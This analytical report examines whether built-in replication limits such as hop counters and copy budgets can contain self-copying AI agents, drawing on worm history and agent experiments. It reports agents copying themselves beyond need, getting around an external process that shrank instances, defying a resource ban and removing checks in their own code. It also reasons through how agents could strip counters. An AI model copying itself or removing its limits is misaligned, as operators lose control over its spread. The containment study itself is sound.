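A delay is useful if it lets defenders stop a spread that they couldn't have stopped otherwise. Suppose a security team can clean up an outbreak as long as the newest generation has no more than about 1,000 agents. At one doubling per hour, the team has ten hours from the first copying. If it could handle ten times as many, it would gain only another 3.3 hours. More generally, Takashita writes that the time available for a response grows with the logarithm of the population that the defender is willing to tolerate.

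A one-hour delay gives the team 11 hours instead of ten, which helps only if the team needs between ten and 11 hours to respond. If response times were spread evenly between zero and 48 hours, the extra hour would change the outcome in about one outbreak in 48. A hop limit of 5 delays the spread by about six hours at most, which would change the outcome in one outbreak in eight. These benefits are modest, but a counter takes almost no effort to add.

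The delay also has to come at the right time. A team might notice the outbreak only when 100 machines are sending unusual traffic. With a hop limit of 5, the agents pause to strip the counter when there are 63 of them, so the pause delays the alarm as much as the spread. The limit therefore gives the team no extra time between the alarm and the thousandth agent. An early pause helps more if the alarm doesn't depend on the size of the outbreak, as with a nightly security scan. A recurring delay helps in either case, because it continues after the alarm.

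Organizations often take much longer than a few hours to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, the median time from a break-in to its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days in espionage cases. A population that doubled every hour for 14 days would run out of machines long before anyone noticed it, so a setback of six hours would make no practical difference.

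Those figures may be a poor guide to self-copying agents, since many human intruders try to avoid detection. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointed out that copying a full language model differs greatly from copying a small worm. Moving more than 100 gigabytes to each new machine would probably attract attention on a well-monitored company network. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers are detectable in principle, as are unusual GPU use and network scanning. But they note that large transfers are routine in organizations that run AI models, and that new copies could appear faster than people can respond by hand. If a team noticed the first large transfer and cut off the machine within an hour or two, a hop limit of 5 would make no difference, because no agent would have reached it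 yet.

A removable limit could make more difference if the agents spread slowly. Suppose each generation takes three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate, and defenders discover the outbreak on day 14. Without a limit, they would find 31 agents. A hop limit of 5 would make no difference by then, because the first agents wouldn't reach it until day 15. With a hop limit of 3, eight agents would reach it on day 9. If each had an independent 10% chance of removing the limit, defenders would find about 17 agents on average, and there would be a 43% chance that the spread had already ended.

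Editing the counter takes an hour, which hardly matters when a generation takes three days. The benefit comes from the agents that obey the limit. If one of the eight removes it, the spread restarts from that single agent and takes nine days to produce eight agents again, compared with three hours at the faster pace. Defenders could do a lot in nine days if they were watching, but household devices rarely have a security team, and Zhou and Freeman warn that there would be no central point at which to shut such agents off.

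## Do weak limits prevent accidental copying?

A replication limit works best on agents that obey it, and an agent that multiplies by mistake has no reason to disobey. If a program copies itself because of a bug, the next copy fails once its counter reaches zero, because the bug gives the program no code to reset or remove the counter. Household fuses prevent fires in a similar way, even though anyone can pull them out, because a short circuit doesn't remove the fuse. This is the strongest argument for a built-in limit, since it doesn't require the limit to be hard to remove.

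Whether a weak limit works depends on why the agent is copying itself. In accidental copying, the extra copies serve no purpose, even to the agent. A loop may never end, or the programmer may misjudge how fast the program will multiply, as Robert Morris did with his worm in 1988. In task-driven copying, the agent makes a copy because it expects the copy to help with its job. It may be taking an instruction such as "keep the service running" more literally than its operators meant. Operators would probably call both kinds accidents, but refusing another copy ends only the first. An agent with a task still has a reason to copy itself and may look for a way around the limit.

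### Endless loops in agent software

Agents work in loops: the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. If the model decides when the work is finished and the program sets no maximum number of steps, the loop may never end.

Hou, Wang and colleagues searched 6,549 public agent projects, about 33 million lines of code, for such loops (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, July 2026). Their tool analysed the code without running it. It traced the paths by which an agent could return to the same step, picked out those that repeated something costly or kept adding to the agent's stored data, and checked whether any limit covered the whole path. It flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

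One of the 68 loops was in a virtual assistant published by the chip company Nvidia. If the model gave an empty answer, the program added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt also lengthened the stored conversation. Across all the projects, unlimited retries after a failure accounted for 17 of the loops, and conversations between agents with no limit on turns accounted for 14.

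These loops could run forever, but they are not recorded cases of loops that did. The affected projects make up less than 1% of those searched, although the tool missed some loops, and the researchers found seven more by checking the results of two other search methods. All 68 loops lacked an effective limit because only loops without one were counted. More revealingly, popular frameworks for building agents already offer a maximum number of turns or iterations, but developers can leave the setting out, turn it off or put it where it doesn't cover the loop.

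*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents in real use overran their budgets. Retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are, because it includes only projects where something went wrong.

Repeated calls to a model are not self-copying. Delegation, in which an agent starts another agent to do part of its work, comes closer. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing an agent's working memory, warns that an agent may hand its whole task to a sub-agent with identical instructions. The sub-agent may do the same, and so on, in an endless chain of agents that never do any work.

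Developers already use something like a hop limit to prevent accidental copying. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent can start further sub-agents, and a depth limit, set to 3 by default, keeps the tree from growing forever. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes stopping at the grandchildren of the first agent and allowing each child at most 30 minutes, which amounts to a hop limit of 2 with a lifetime counter. *LCM* has no fixed depth limit. Instead, a sub-agent that wants to delegate must state which work it is handing over and which it will do itself. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation. This rule doesn't block a long chain of useful work, but it relies on the agent to describe that work honestly.

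A simple limit would probably stop most of the loops that Hou and colleagues found. In one confirmed case, the loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. A model that can only write text and request searches can't edit the program that calls it, so a limit set in that program would be external to the model. But a self-copying agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to change its own limit.

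Hou and colleagues advise framework developers to enforce limits where the loop arises, with a default budget for the whole path, instead of offering optional limits on individual parts. A ten-turn limit on one agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting it. Copy budgets have the same weakness when every new agent gets a fresh one, so a budget meant to stop accidental copying has to be shared by the original agent and all copies descended from it.

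### Copying to keep a service running

The Agent Matrix tests, which Zhang and colleagues first presented in September 2025, examined whether agents copy themselves when nobody asks them to. The researchers gave 21 model variants ordinary maintenance work in two scenarios and ran each variant ten times per scenario. The agents worked on Kubernetes, a widely used system for starting and managing copies of programs across a group of machines called a cluster.

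In the first scenario, the agent was part of an online service that became overloaded. Its instructions were to restore the service to a healthy state and didn't mention copying. Three running instances were enough, so the agent needed to make two copies of itself, much as a human administrator would have added capacity. Eighteen of the 21 variants copied themselves in at least one run, and 14 made more copies than necessary in at least one.

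Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies in every run, or 20 in ten runs. Qwen-2.5-72b made 66, more than necessary in every run. GPT-4o made 38, although it made too many in only one run. If its other nine runs produced at most two copies each, that run produced at least 20. An operator who had watched the agent behave well several times might not have expected this.

Some of the excess came from mistakes. In one run, GPT-4o tried to enlarge a service that didn't exist and then started a new set of copies, which did not relieve the overloaded original. An agent using Qwen3-8b enlarged an unrelated service, first to five instances and then to ten.

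Agents could also copy themselves again before the first copy had taken effect. In one recorded run, Qwen3-8b considered that its new copy might not be ready or that the load figures might be out of date, and it checked before doing more. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of runs with too many copies rose from 50% to 70% for Qwen3-8b and from 80% to 100% for Qwen3-32b, though this is a difference of only two runs in ten for each model. A compulsory wait between copies might still help prevent this kind of mistake.

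A hop limit of 3 would probably have prevented none of the excess copies. In the published command records, the original agent orders every copy itself, so they all belong to generation 1. A copy budget would have worked better. A budget of two would have left the Claude runs unchanged and reduced Qwen-2.5-72b's copies from 66 to 20. But it might not have stopped Qwen3-8b from scaling up the wrong service, because that agent was copying a different program.

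The second scenario gave the agent a clearer task-related reason to copy itself. An automated process kept shutting down instances to free up resources, and the agent had instructions to keep its service available. Eleven of the 21 variants made too many copies in at least some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, although neither had made unnecessary copies in the first scenario.

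In seven runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service that the automated process wasn't shrinking. The instructions didn't rule this out and the researchers counted it as completing the task, so the agent wasn't disobeying. But the process was in effect an external limit on the number of instances, and the agent treated it as a problem to solve. In one run, the agent already had three working copies in a new service when it checked the old service, saw it was still shrinking, and set up three more.

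Zhang and colleagues also mention a misconfigured agent that added copies indefinitely on a user's cluster, which would be a real case of the first scenario. They give no source or details, so the evidence that such accidents happen outside tests is weak.

### A ban on using more resources

The researchers also repeated the overload scenario with a prohibition. In one version, the instructions added that the agent was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". Another version kept this ban and added a threat that, if the agent failed, its instance would shut down and another agent would replace it. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* first reported the results.

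The experiment tested four models, with ten runs in each condition. The table shows the number of runs in which each model copied itself and, in brackets, the number in which it made too many copies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32b ran without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 (6) | 2 (0) | 3 (2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
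| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Qwen3-32b | 10 (10) | 9 (7) | 9 (7) |

The copying rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% to 20% under the ban and rose to 30% with the threat. Its rate of excessive copying fell from 50% to zero under the ban and rose to 20% with the threat, according to the main text, although the 2025 edition's tables give the starting figure as 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Zhang and colleagues write that the whole Claude series complied perfectly, but in their table Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every run.

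The ban almost certainly affected o4-mini. If it had made no difference, a gap as wide as nine runs versus two would arise less than 1% of the time. The evidence about the threat is much weaker, because the increase from 20% to 30% comes from a single run. If the true rate were 25% in both conditions, the runs with the threat would show more copying about 40% of the time. The increase in excessive copying, from none to two, could also easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

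All four models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* introduces 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its table of self-replication results covers the same 21 older variants. It summarises the ban experiment without repeating it. It does test prompt-based restrictions on a different problem, unsafe habits in agents that build up their own memory and tools. Explicit safety reminders helped in some of those cases but left a substantial risk.

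### From an instruction to a counter

The ban was only an instruction, so it was easier to ignore than a counter. To make the same copies under a working counter, Qwen3-32b would have had to find the counter and change it, and it might have given up instead.

A counter could also work less well than the ban did. An agent given an instruction knows in advance what its operators want, but an agent that runs into an unexplained counter may see only a failed copy and try to fix it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never tried to copy itself under the ban, so its runs don't show how it would respond to an unexplained counter. A clearly explained counter might combine the advantages of a counter and a ban.

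The ban's wording makes the comparison harder. It didn't mention copying, and almost anything an agent does on a cluster consumes some resources, so obeying it literally would make the task impossible. Claude Sonnet 4 may have read it as a warning not to disturb other services. It never made more than the two copies the task needed, which fits that reading better than defiance. A limit of two copies would be less ambiguous.

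The copying was also unusually easy. The agents used ordinary management commands and the cluster's software handled the remaining steps, so the agents needed few of the skills required to install themselves on an unfamiliar machine. The copies of o4-mini and Claude contained only the agent program and its settings, not the model. All the copies remained in one cluster, where an administrator could find and delete them.

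In a well-run cluster, an administrator can also set an external quota, so a built-in counter adds little. But Zhang and colleagues argue that individual developers and small teams often give agents direct control of a cluster without such protections. A counter could help more there, but only if it is on by default, because someone who never sets a quota is unlikely to set a counter either.

### When the limit blocks the task

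An agent may remove a weak replication limit if the limit seems to get in the way of its job. Suppose an agent has a budget of two copies and the load figures on its service are stuck at "overloaded". It makes two copies, sees no improvement and raises the budget to make a third. Since the figures never improve, it keeps copying itself. The original fault was an accident and the agent was only trying to do its job, but it has removed the limit that was supposed to prevent accidental copying. Something similar happened in the Toronto experiment, where a faulty check stopped new copies and their parents removed it.

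A removable limit can still prevent many accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 runaway incidents. In 60 of them, ordinary code does the copying and nothing tries to change the limit. In the other 40, an agent has both a reason to continue and the ability to edit the limit, and it does so 30% of the time. The limit then stops 88 incidents and fails in 12. That failure rate would be unacceptable for containing a hostile agent, but for accidents it is much better than letting all 100 continue.

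False stops make the calculation less favorable. Suppose the 100 incidents occur among 10,000 jobs, and another 500 jobs legitimately need more copies than the limit allows. At the same 30% removal rate, 150 agents would remove their limits to finish useful work. The removals might do no immediate harm, but the agents' copies would have no protection against the next bug. Operators would also see five false stops for every real accident and might turn the limit off themselves.

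A higher limit would prevent most removals by agents doing legitimate jobs. If only 20 such jobs exceeded it, about six agents would remove it. Accidents would grow larger before they stopped, but they wouldn't last much longer. In a population that doubles each generation, raising the maximum from 15 agents to 100 allows fewer than three more generations. However, more agents may reach the higher limit together in an accident, and any of them might remove it.

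Operators can also give the agent a way to ask for more capacity when it reaches the limit. In the ban experiment, o4-mini mostly kept checking the load without acting, and neither o4-mini nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task in any of their ten runs under the ban alone. The harness accepted only a command to run or a statement that the work was finished, so the agents had no direct way to ask a person whether they could add capacity. An agent that can ask for a third copy, and get an answer before the service fails, has less reason to change the limit itself.

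## Can an agent be able to copy itself but unable to remove its limit?

An agent may have a reason to exceed its replication limit but lack the skill to remove it. People who expect built-in limits to stop weak agents are relying on this. Their argument applies only to agents that can copy themselves but can't edit the limit, because an agent too weak to copy itself doesn't need one and an agent that can edit its own program can remove it. The argument matters little if hardly any agents fall between these two levels of skill.

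Ordinary computer worms can all copy themselves but can't remove their own limits. A worm runs a fixed program. Some worms scramble their code to avoid recognition, but none can read its own instructions and deliberately change one. Several well-known worms had built-in limits, and their histories show how well such limits work when the program can't change them.

### Worms that carried limits

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm in November 1988. He wanted no more than one copy on each machine, since several copies would slow the machine down and attract attention. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court ruling that upheld his conviction, describes how the worm would check each machine for an existing copy and not copy itself if the machine reported one. But Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely,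 so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

Morris had badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. If one in seven attempts adds a copy, a machine reached 70 times collects about ten extra copies, and many machines became too slow to use. He had also counted on people restarting their computers every week or two, which would have cleared the worm from memory, but copies piled up within hours.

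Eugene Spafford's analysis of the code, *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), describes a slightly different check. Two copies on one machine would find each other, and a random draw decided which should quit. One copy in seven skipped the test, and a copy that lost the draw kept working for a while before it quit. On either account, the limit failed because the worm's author had weakened it before release, not because anyone removed it.

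Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, followed a monthly calendar. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, then flooded a White House web address with traffic, and went dormant near the end of the month. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours, before the date changed and the spread almost stopped.

The dormant copies never reactivated, so the worm should have died out, but it returned on 1 August. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) attributes the return to machines with wrong clocks. If a machine's clock showed a date early enough in the month, the worm didn't reach its stopping date and kept looking for targets. This made little difference in late July, because newly infected machines with the right date wouldn't pass the worm on, but from 1 August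 they would. A few wrong clocks were enough to restart the outbreak, again without anyone editing the worm.

Code Red II, a different worm that used the same weakness in the same servers, had an expiry date that its copies could not remove themselves. Once 2001 was over, it restarted the infected machine instead of spreading. In March 2003 a version called CodeRed.F appeared, in which somebody had edited the code so that the expiry date no longer had any practical effect. According to the antivirus company Symantec, it differed from Code Red II in only two bytes.

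Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's analysis, describes two limits on its spread. Once a USB drive had infected three computers, the worm deleted itself from the drive. The worm also had an expiry date, 24 June 2012.

The USB limit worked as written, but Symantec still counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010. Each newly infected drive could infect three computers, so the limit had the same weakness as a copy budget that resets in every new agent. If every infected computer passed the worm to one new drive, and each drive infected three more computers, ten rounds would reach 88,573 computers without any drive exceeding its limit. Stuxnet could also spread directly across local networks, which the USB limit didn't cover. The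 expiry date seems to have worked, but by then researchers had been studying the worm for two years.

WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and demanded payment to unlock them. Each copy first tried to reach a long, meaningless web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered it on the day of the outbreak, as he recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Most new copies then shut down immediately. Copies that couldn't reach the address, for example because a company's network sent all web traffic through an intermediate server, kept running.

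Altered versions appeared within two days. Matt Suiche, another researcher, described them in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* (2017). One looked for a different address, which he registered. Another had no working check, but its file-encrypting part was damaged, so it spread without doing its main harm. Someone had edited the finished program. *WannaCry Aftershock* (Mackenzie, 2019), a report from the security company Sophos, found that two years later the original had almost disappeared, while versions that got past the check were still trying to infect machines. The check had worked on the copies that kept it, so mostly altered versions survived.

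Attackers had practical reasons for these limits. Morris didn't want anyone to notice his worm, and Code Red's calendar made every infected machine attack one target at the same time. Stuxnet's makers probably wanted to keep it near its target and delay its discovery. Hutchins suspects that WannaCry's check was meant to detect researchers' test systems rather than to serve as an off switch. Researchers often study malicious software in closed systems that answer every web request, so an answer from an address that didn't exist would suggest that the program was running in one. An attacker who deploys an AI agent might want a limit for similar reasons, and would have the same trouble as a defender in enforcing it.

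These worms ran on well over half a million machines, and no copy removed its own limit. The limits still failed because of poor design, wrong clocks or a person editing the worm's code. Outsiders removed WannaCry's limit after about two days, but Code Red II's was removed more than a year after the worm had expired. An AI agent may be able to both copy itself and edit out its own limit, so the delay before an outsider makes the edit could disappear.

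### How small a model can copy

If some agents can copy themselves but not edit a counter, they probably use small models. Evidence about how small a model can be and still copy itself therefore helps show where to look for them.

In experiments that Zhou and Freeman published on 12 October 2026, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and a copy that carries its own model can't do anything until inference works. The hardware ranged from a small Nvidia circuit board to Apple computers and one of Google's data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

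Copying involves more than setting up inference, so the researchers tested a longer sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent had to move from one machine to the next, transfer the files and start a model there. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the sequence unaided. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models had a way to ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they couldn't use it effectively.

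GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1% as many parameters. The devices had an open port that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. It also reports harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed.

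Kurtzer's objection to the word "self-replication" is fair, since the new copy was a different and much weaker model, and this difference also matters for replication limits. If GLM-5.2's harness had contained a hop counter and passed it on, Llama 3.1 8B might well have been unable to remove it. But Llama probably couldn't have completed the copying sequence either, so there would have been no further copying for the counter to prevent. GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence, and a model that can install and configure software on eight machines in a row can very likely change a number in a file. Neither model looks like an agent that can copy but can't edit the counter.

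The 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, is a better candidate. It managed a difficult part of copying on most of the hardware, but small models made mistakes when they had to put all the parts together. It might become a working self-copying agent if somebody supplied the missing parts as ready-made software. Nobody gave it a counter, so we don't know whether it could then remove one. But getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware largely consists of installing software, reading error messages and changing settings, and changing a counter in a settings file takes the same skills.

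Small models may also improve as a line of copies grows. When Qwen3.5-9B passed notes from one generation to the next, its success at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. Similarly, an agent at its limit might try to edit the counter file, fail, and leave a note about what went wrong. Later agents could then draw on the experience of the whole line when trying to remove the limit. Notes can also help keep the limit in place, if an early agent records that the counter is a safety measure and later agents respect it.

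Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection is rough because it relies on a general index of AI capability, not on copying tests. It does not directly cover editing, but a model that gets better at copying will very likely get better at changing files too.

### What earlier tests recorded

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already reported copying by much older models. In their first study, they ran ten trials on each of two models. Meta's Llama31-70B-Instruct produced a separate working replica in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%. The same study showed, in an experiment with an altered start script, that replicas inherit changes. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* stresses that the agents were following instructions and had tools for working with the operating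 system. In March 2025 the Fudan researchers reported a larger test, in which 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves without human help.

The agents' actions while copying themselves are better evidence of whether they could edit out a limit than the totals are. When they ran into missing files and software conflicts, they stopped the conflicting programs or restarted the system. None of these actions removed a limit, but an agent that stops a program because it is an obstacle has most of what it needs to get past a check that blocks it.

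In the test, 11 of the 32 systems copied themselves, but this doesn't show whether they could also have removed a replication limit, because the test didn't include one. A limit would have made no difference to the 21 systems that failed to copy themselves. It would have constrained only those of the 11 that couldn't edit its counter, which would be none if all 11 could edit it and six if only five could.

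RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, comes closer to separating the skills, because it breaks copying into 86 tasks and scores each one. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication as of spring 2025, although they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Models can evidently have some of the skills for copying without having others, so it is at least possible for an agent to have every skill it needs to copy itself but lack the skill to edit out its limit. RepliBench doesn't show whether that happens, because removing a replication limit isn't among the four areas it covers.

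### The case that there is almost no gap

Suppose copying without special tools takes five steps, editing a counter takes one, and a model is equally likely to succeed at every step. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a copy in 33% of attempts (0.8⁵) and edits the counter in 80%. A weaker model that succeeds at each step half the time completes a copy in 3% of attempts and edits the counter in 50%. Under these assumptions, no model is better at copying than at editing the counter.

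The assumptions favour this conclusion because they make editing no harder than a typical copying step. Editing could be harder, since the agent has to work out that a counter stopped it, find where the program checks the number, and change it without breaking anything else. If editing, like copying, took five equally difficult steps, the weaker model would succeed at each job 3% of the time. But the jobs overlap, because copying on an unfamiliar machine includes finding out why a copy failed. An agent that reaches generation 3 or 5 has probably come from a line that has diagnosed such failures several times.

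Time isn't much of an obstacle either, even on very poor hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 cheap television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. They estimate that at that speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host. In that time it could write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. If removing a counter took 2,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, it would take about an hour and a half, or 1% to 2% of the effort of the setup. A model that can keep track of its work for three days is unlikely to run out of time for a job of that size.

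An agent can also try more than once to remove its limit if it edits a new copy of itself, as the parent agents in Toronto did with the environment check. If the edit goes wrong, the agent loses only that copy. A bad edit to its own running program might stop it for good, which would protect the limit to some extent.

Since one success can be enough, even a model that rarely manages to remove the limit may escape it. If it removes the counter in only 5% of encounters, 32 agents acting independently have an 81% chance of at least one success. An agent therefore counts as "unable" only if it almost never succeeds. Worms met that standard because they had no means of trying, but a language model that can write to its own files always has some chance.

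### How ready-made tools could open one

This argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent does the copying itself, since a program can do most of it. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an innovation specialist quoted by Live Science, said the agents in Palisade Research's tests moved their weights with common Linux file-transfer tools, and he called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". If somebody packages the transfer, installation and startup into one command, a model needs only enough skill to run it.

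In the five-step example, suppose a tool reduces copying to one step that works 95% of the time for any model. The weaker model would then copy itself in 95% of attempts but still edit the counter correctly in only half. A model that almost never edits a file correctly would copy itself just as often but almost never remove its limit. In the extreme case, a script does all the copying and the model only answers questions or sorts email, so the agent can no more remove its limit than Code Red could.

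The Toronto agents needed copying tools to copy themselves reliably, but they edited two restrictions in their own code without help. A built-in limit requires the opposite gap in ability, with agents able to copy themselves but unable to remove the limit. One model is a small sample, and the agents that made the edits may have succeeded by luck where many others would have failed. But this is the only published experiment with both copying tools and removable restrictions, and it counts against such a gap.

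A smaller model might give a different result. Developers now put models much smaller than the Toronto one into phones and household devices. An agent built on one of those, with a good copying tool, might spread even if it can't edit a file. A limit could restrict that agent for as long as its model stayed the same. If the tool can also download a newer model, the agent might become able to remove its limit, even if nobody intended that.

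Where the counter is stored also matters. A number in a readable settings file takes the least skill to change. If the copying tool is a compiled program (one already translated into machine instructions), a counter inside it is harder to find, even if changing it means editing only two bytes. A more capable agent could write its own copying tool, but that would take roughly the skill the ready-made tool was supposed to replace. So for a short time, the counter might limit every agent that depends on the tool. This is probably the most favourable arrangement for a built-in limit, but it stops working as soon as anyone publishes a version of the tool without the counter, as somebody did with WannaCry.

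The difference between the two kinds of program could matter in practice for a hybrid worm that Tom's Hardware describes, in which ordinary code handles routine operations and a model steps in only when something unexpected happens. If the program stops quietly when its counter reaches zero, the model never runs and has no chance to edit anything. If the program instead reports the stop as a failed copy, it calls the same model to fix the failure, and the model could remove the limit. A programmer who adds a counter to prevent accidents loses nothing by making the program stop quietly, but an attacker who builds a hybrid worm has no reason to do so.

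### A test of both skills

Measuring the gap requires a different experiment from measuring the removal rate, because an agent that leaves a counter alone may be unable to remove it or may have chosen not to. To test ability alone, testers would tell the agent to remove the counter and keep copying, in a closed network with an external limit. They would have the same model attempt two tasks on the same machines, making a working copy and removing the limit, and record which, if either, it completed in each run.

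The gap is the percentage of agents able to copy themselves that cannot remove the limit. Suppose that in 200 runs without copying tools, 40 agents make a working copy, and 38 of those can also remove the limit. The gap is 2 in 40, or 5%. With tools, 160 agents make a copy and 110 of those can remove the limit, so the gap is 50 in 160, or 31%. In this invented example, tools widen the gap, but it is still far too small for containment. If eight agents reach the limit and each independently has a 31% chance of being unable to remove it, the chance that none can remove it is less than one in 10,000.

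Testers should repeat the experiment with models of increasing size, including Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2, whose copying skills are already partly known, and some models well below 9 billion parameters. If the troubleshooting argument is right, models will become able to remove the counter at a smaller size than they need for copying, or at about the same size. If ready-made tools make copying possible at a smaller size than removing the counter, models in some range of sizes will copy reliably with those tools but fail to remove the counter. Developers could then use that range to identify which agents a built-in limit can hold.

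Testers should put the counter in a settings file in some runs and inside a compiled tool in others. They should let only some lines of agents pass notes to their copies, because a model that fails on its own may succeed after four generations of notes. They also need to check that an agent still works after removing its limit, because an edit that deletes the counter but breaks the copying program doesn't let the agent make more copies.

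Testers might need only an afternoon to show that a model can remove its limit, but showing that it can't would take a great many runs. The standard worked out earlier for a hop limit of 5 was that the model succeeds less than once in 3,200 encounters. To establish that at 95% confidence, testers would need about 9,600 independent attempts with no successes.

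## Does removing a limit reveal what an agent intends?

Suppose an operator starts one agent and finds 40 of them a week later. If the agent never had a replication limit, the operator can't tell much from the number alone. A faulty loop may have made the copies, the agent may have read its instructions too broadly, or it may have been spreading on purpose. If the first agent had a hop limit of 3 and each agent could make two copies, the copying should have stopped at 15 agents. At least one agent must have lost its counter, and investigators can look for when that happened.

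Even a limit that is easy to remove can help show what an agent intends. To keep copying itself past the limit, the agent has to remove it, and that separate act is easier to cite as evidence than the copying itself. But this works only if the removal leaves a trace and agents rarely remove limits for innocent reasons.

### Recording a break-in instead of preventing it

Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea compromise recording. A mechanism that reliably records break-ins can sometimes replace one that prevents them. Their example is a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily reach the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will notice. Knowing about the loss can still be valuable. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its plan can make a new one.

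Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that many computers of the 1970s had features that prevented mistakes but couldn't stop a determined user. They wrote that such features might give just enough control that any breach was probably deliberate, but that it would be a mistake to claim these computers had any security. Built-in limits, such as a hop counter in a settings file, are features of the same kind.

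Designers of computer systems rarely relied on compromise recording, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage, such as a bent file cabinet. A clever attacker can also undo changes to the data, including the computer's own record of tampering. An agent, for example, can put a settings file back exactly as it was.

People who guard cargo have more experience with this problem. Johnston's *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) draws on 13 years of testing by his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A seal records that somebody opened a container. Unlike a lock, it isn't meant to resist or delay anyone, so even flimsy paper or plastic can work. Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* lists utility meters among the uses. A meter resembles a hop counter more closely than a container does, because the seal protects a number that somebody has a reason to change,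 and an inspector comes to check it.

Johnston's team had found at least 105 types of attack on seals and could defeat every seal it had studied, but he didn't conclude that seals were useless. Their value depends on what he calls the use protocol, which covers how people install and inspect them, keep records and respond to damage. A hop counter has no such protocol unless someone outside the agent regularly checks it and knows what number to expect.

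### What the law does with weak locks

American copyright law can treat getting past a digital lock as a wrong in itself. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes avoiding, bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure. Congress compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026).

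A lock doesn't have to be strong for the law to protect it. In a 2000 case about a program that decrypted DVDs, the defendants told a federal court in New York that the encryption was too weak to control access effectively. The court rejected this argument because the law would then protect only locks that nobody could get past, which need no protection. It also held that the programmers' reasons for writing the program didn't affect whether other people could lawfully distribute it.

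The comparison with AI agents is limited because motive did not matter to the court. The law can punish someone for removing a weak lock without establishing why they removed it. Investigators may quickly find an agent's edit, but they still need to know why the agent made it to decide what to do next.

The law also distinguishes locks from requests. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had reconfigured its web crawler to ignore these files. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ruled that the files don't control access, because they stop a crawler only if its maker chooses to make it obey them. An earlier ruling in the case, quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, compared them to a sign asking people to keep off a lawn.

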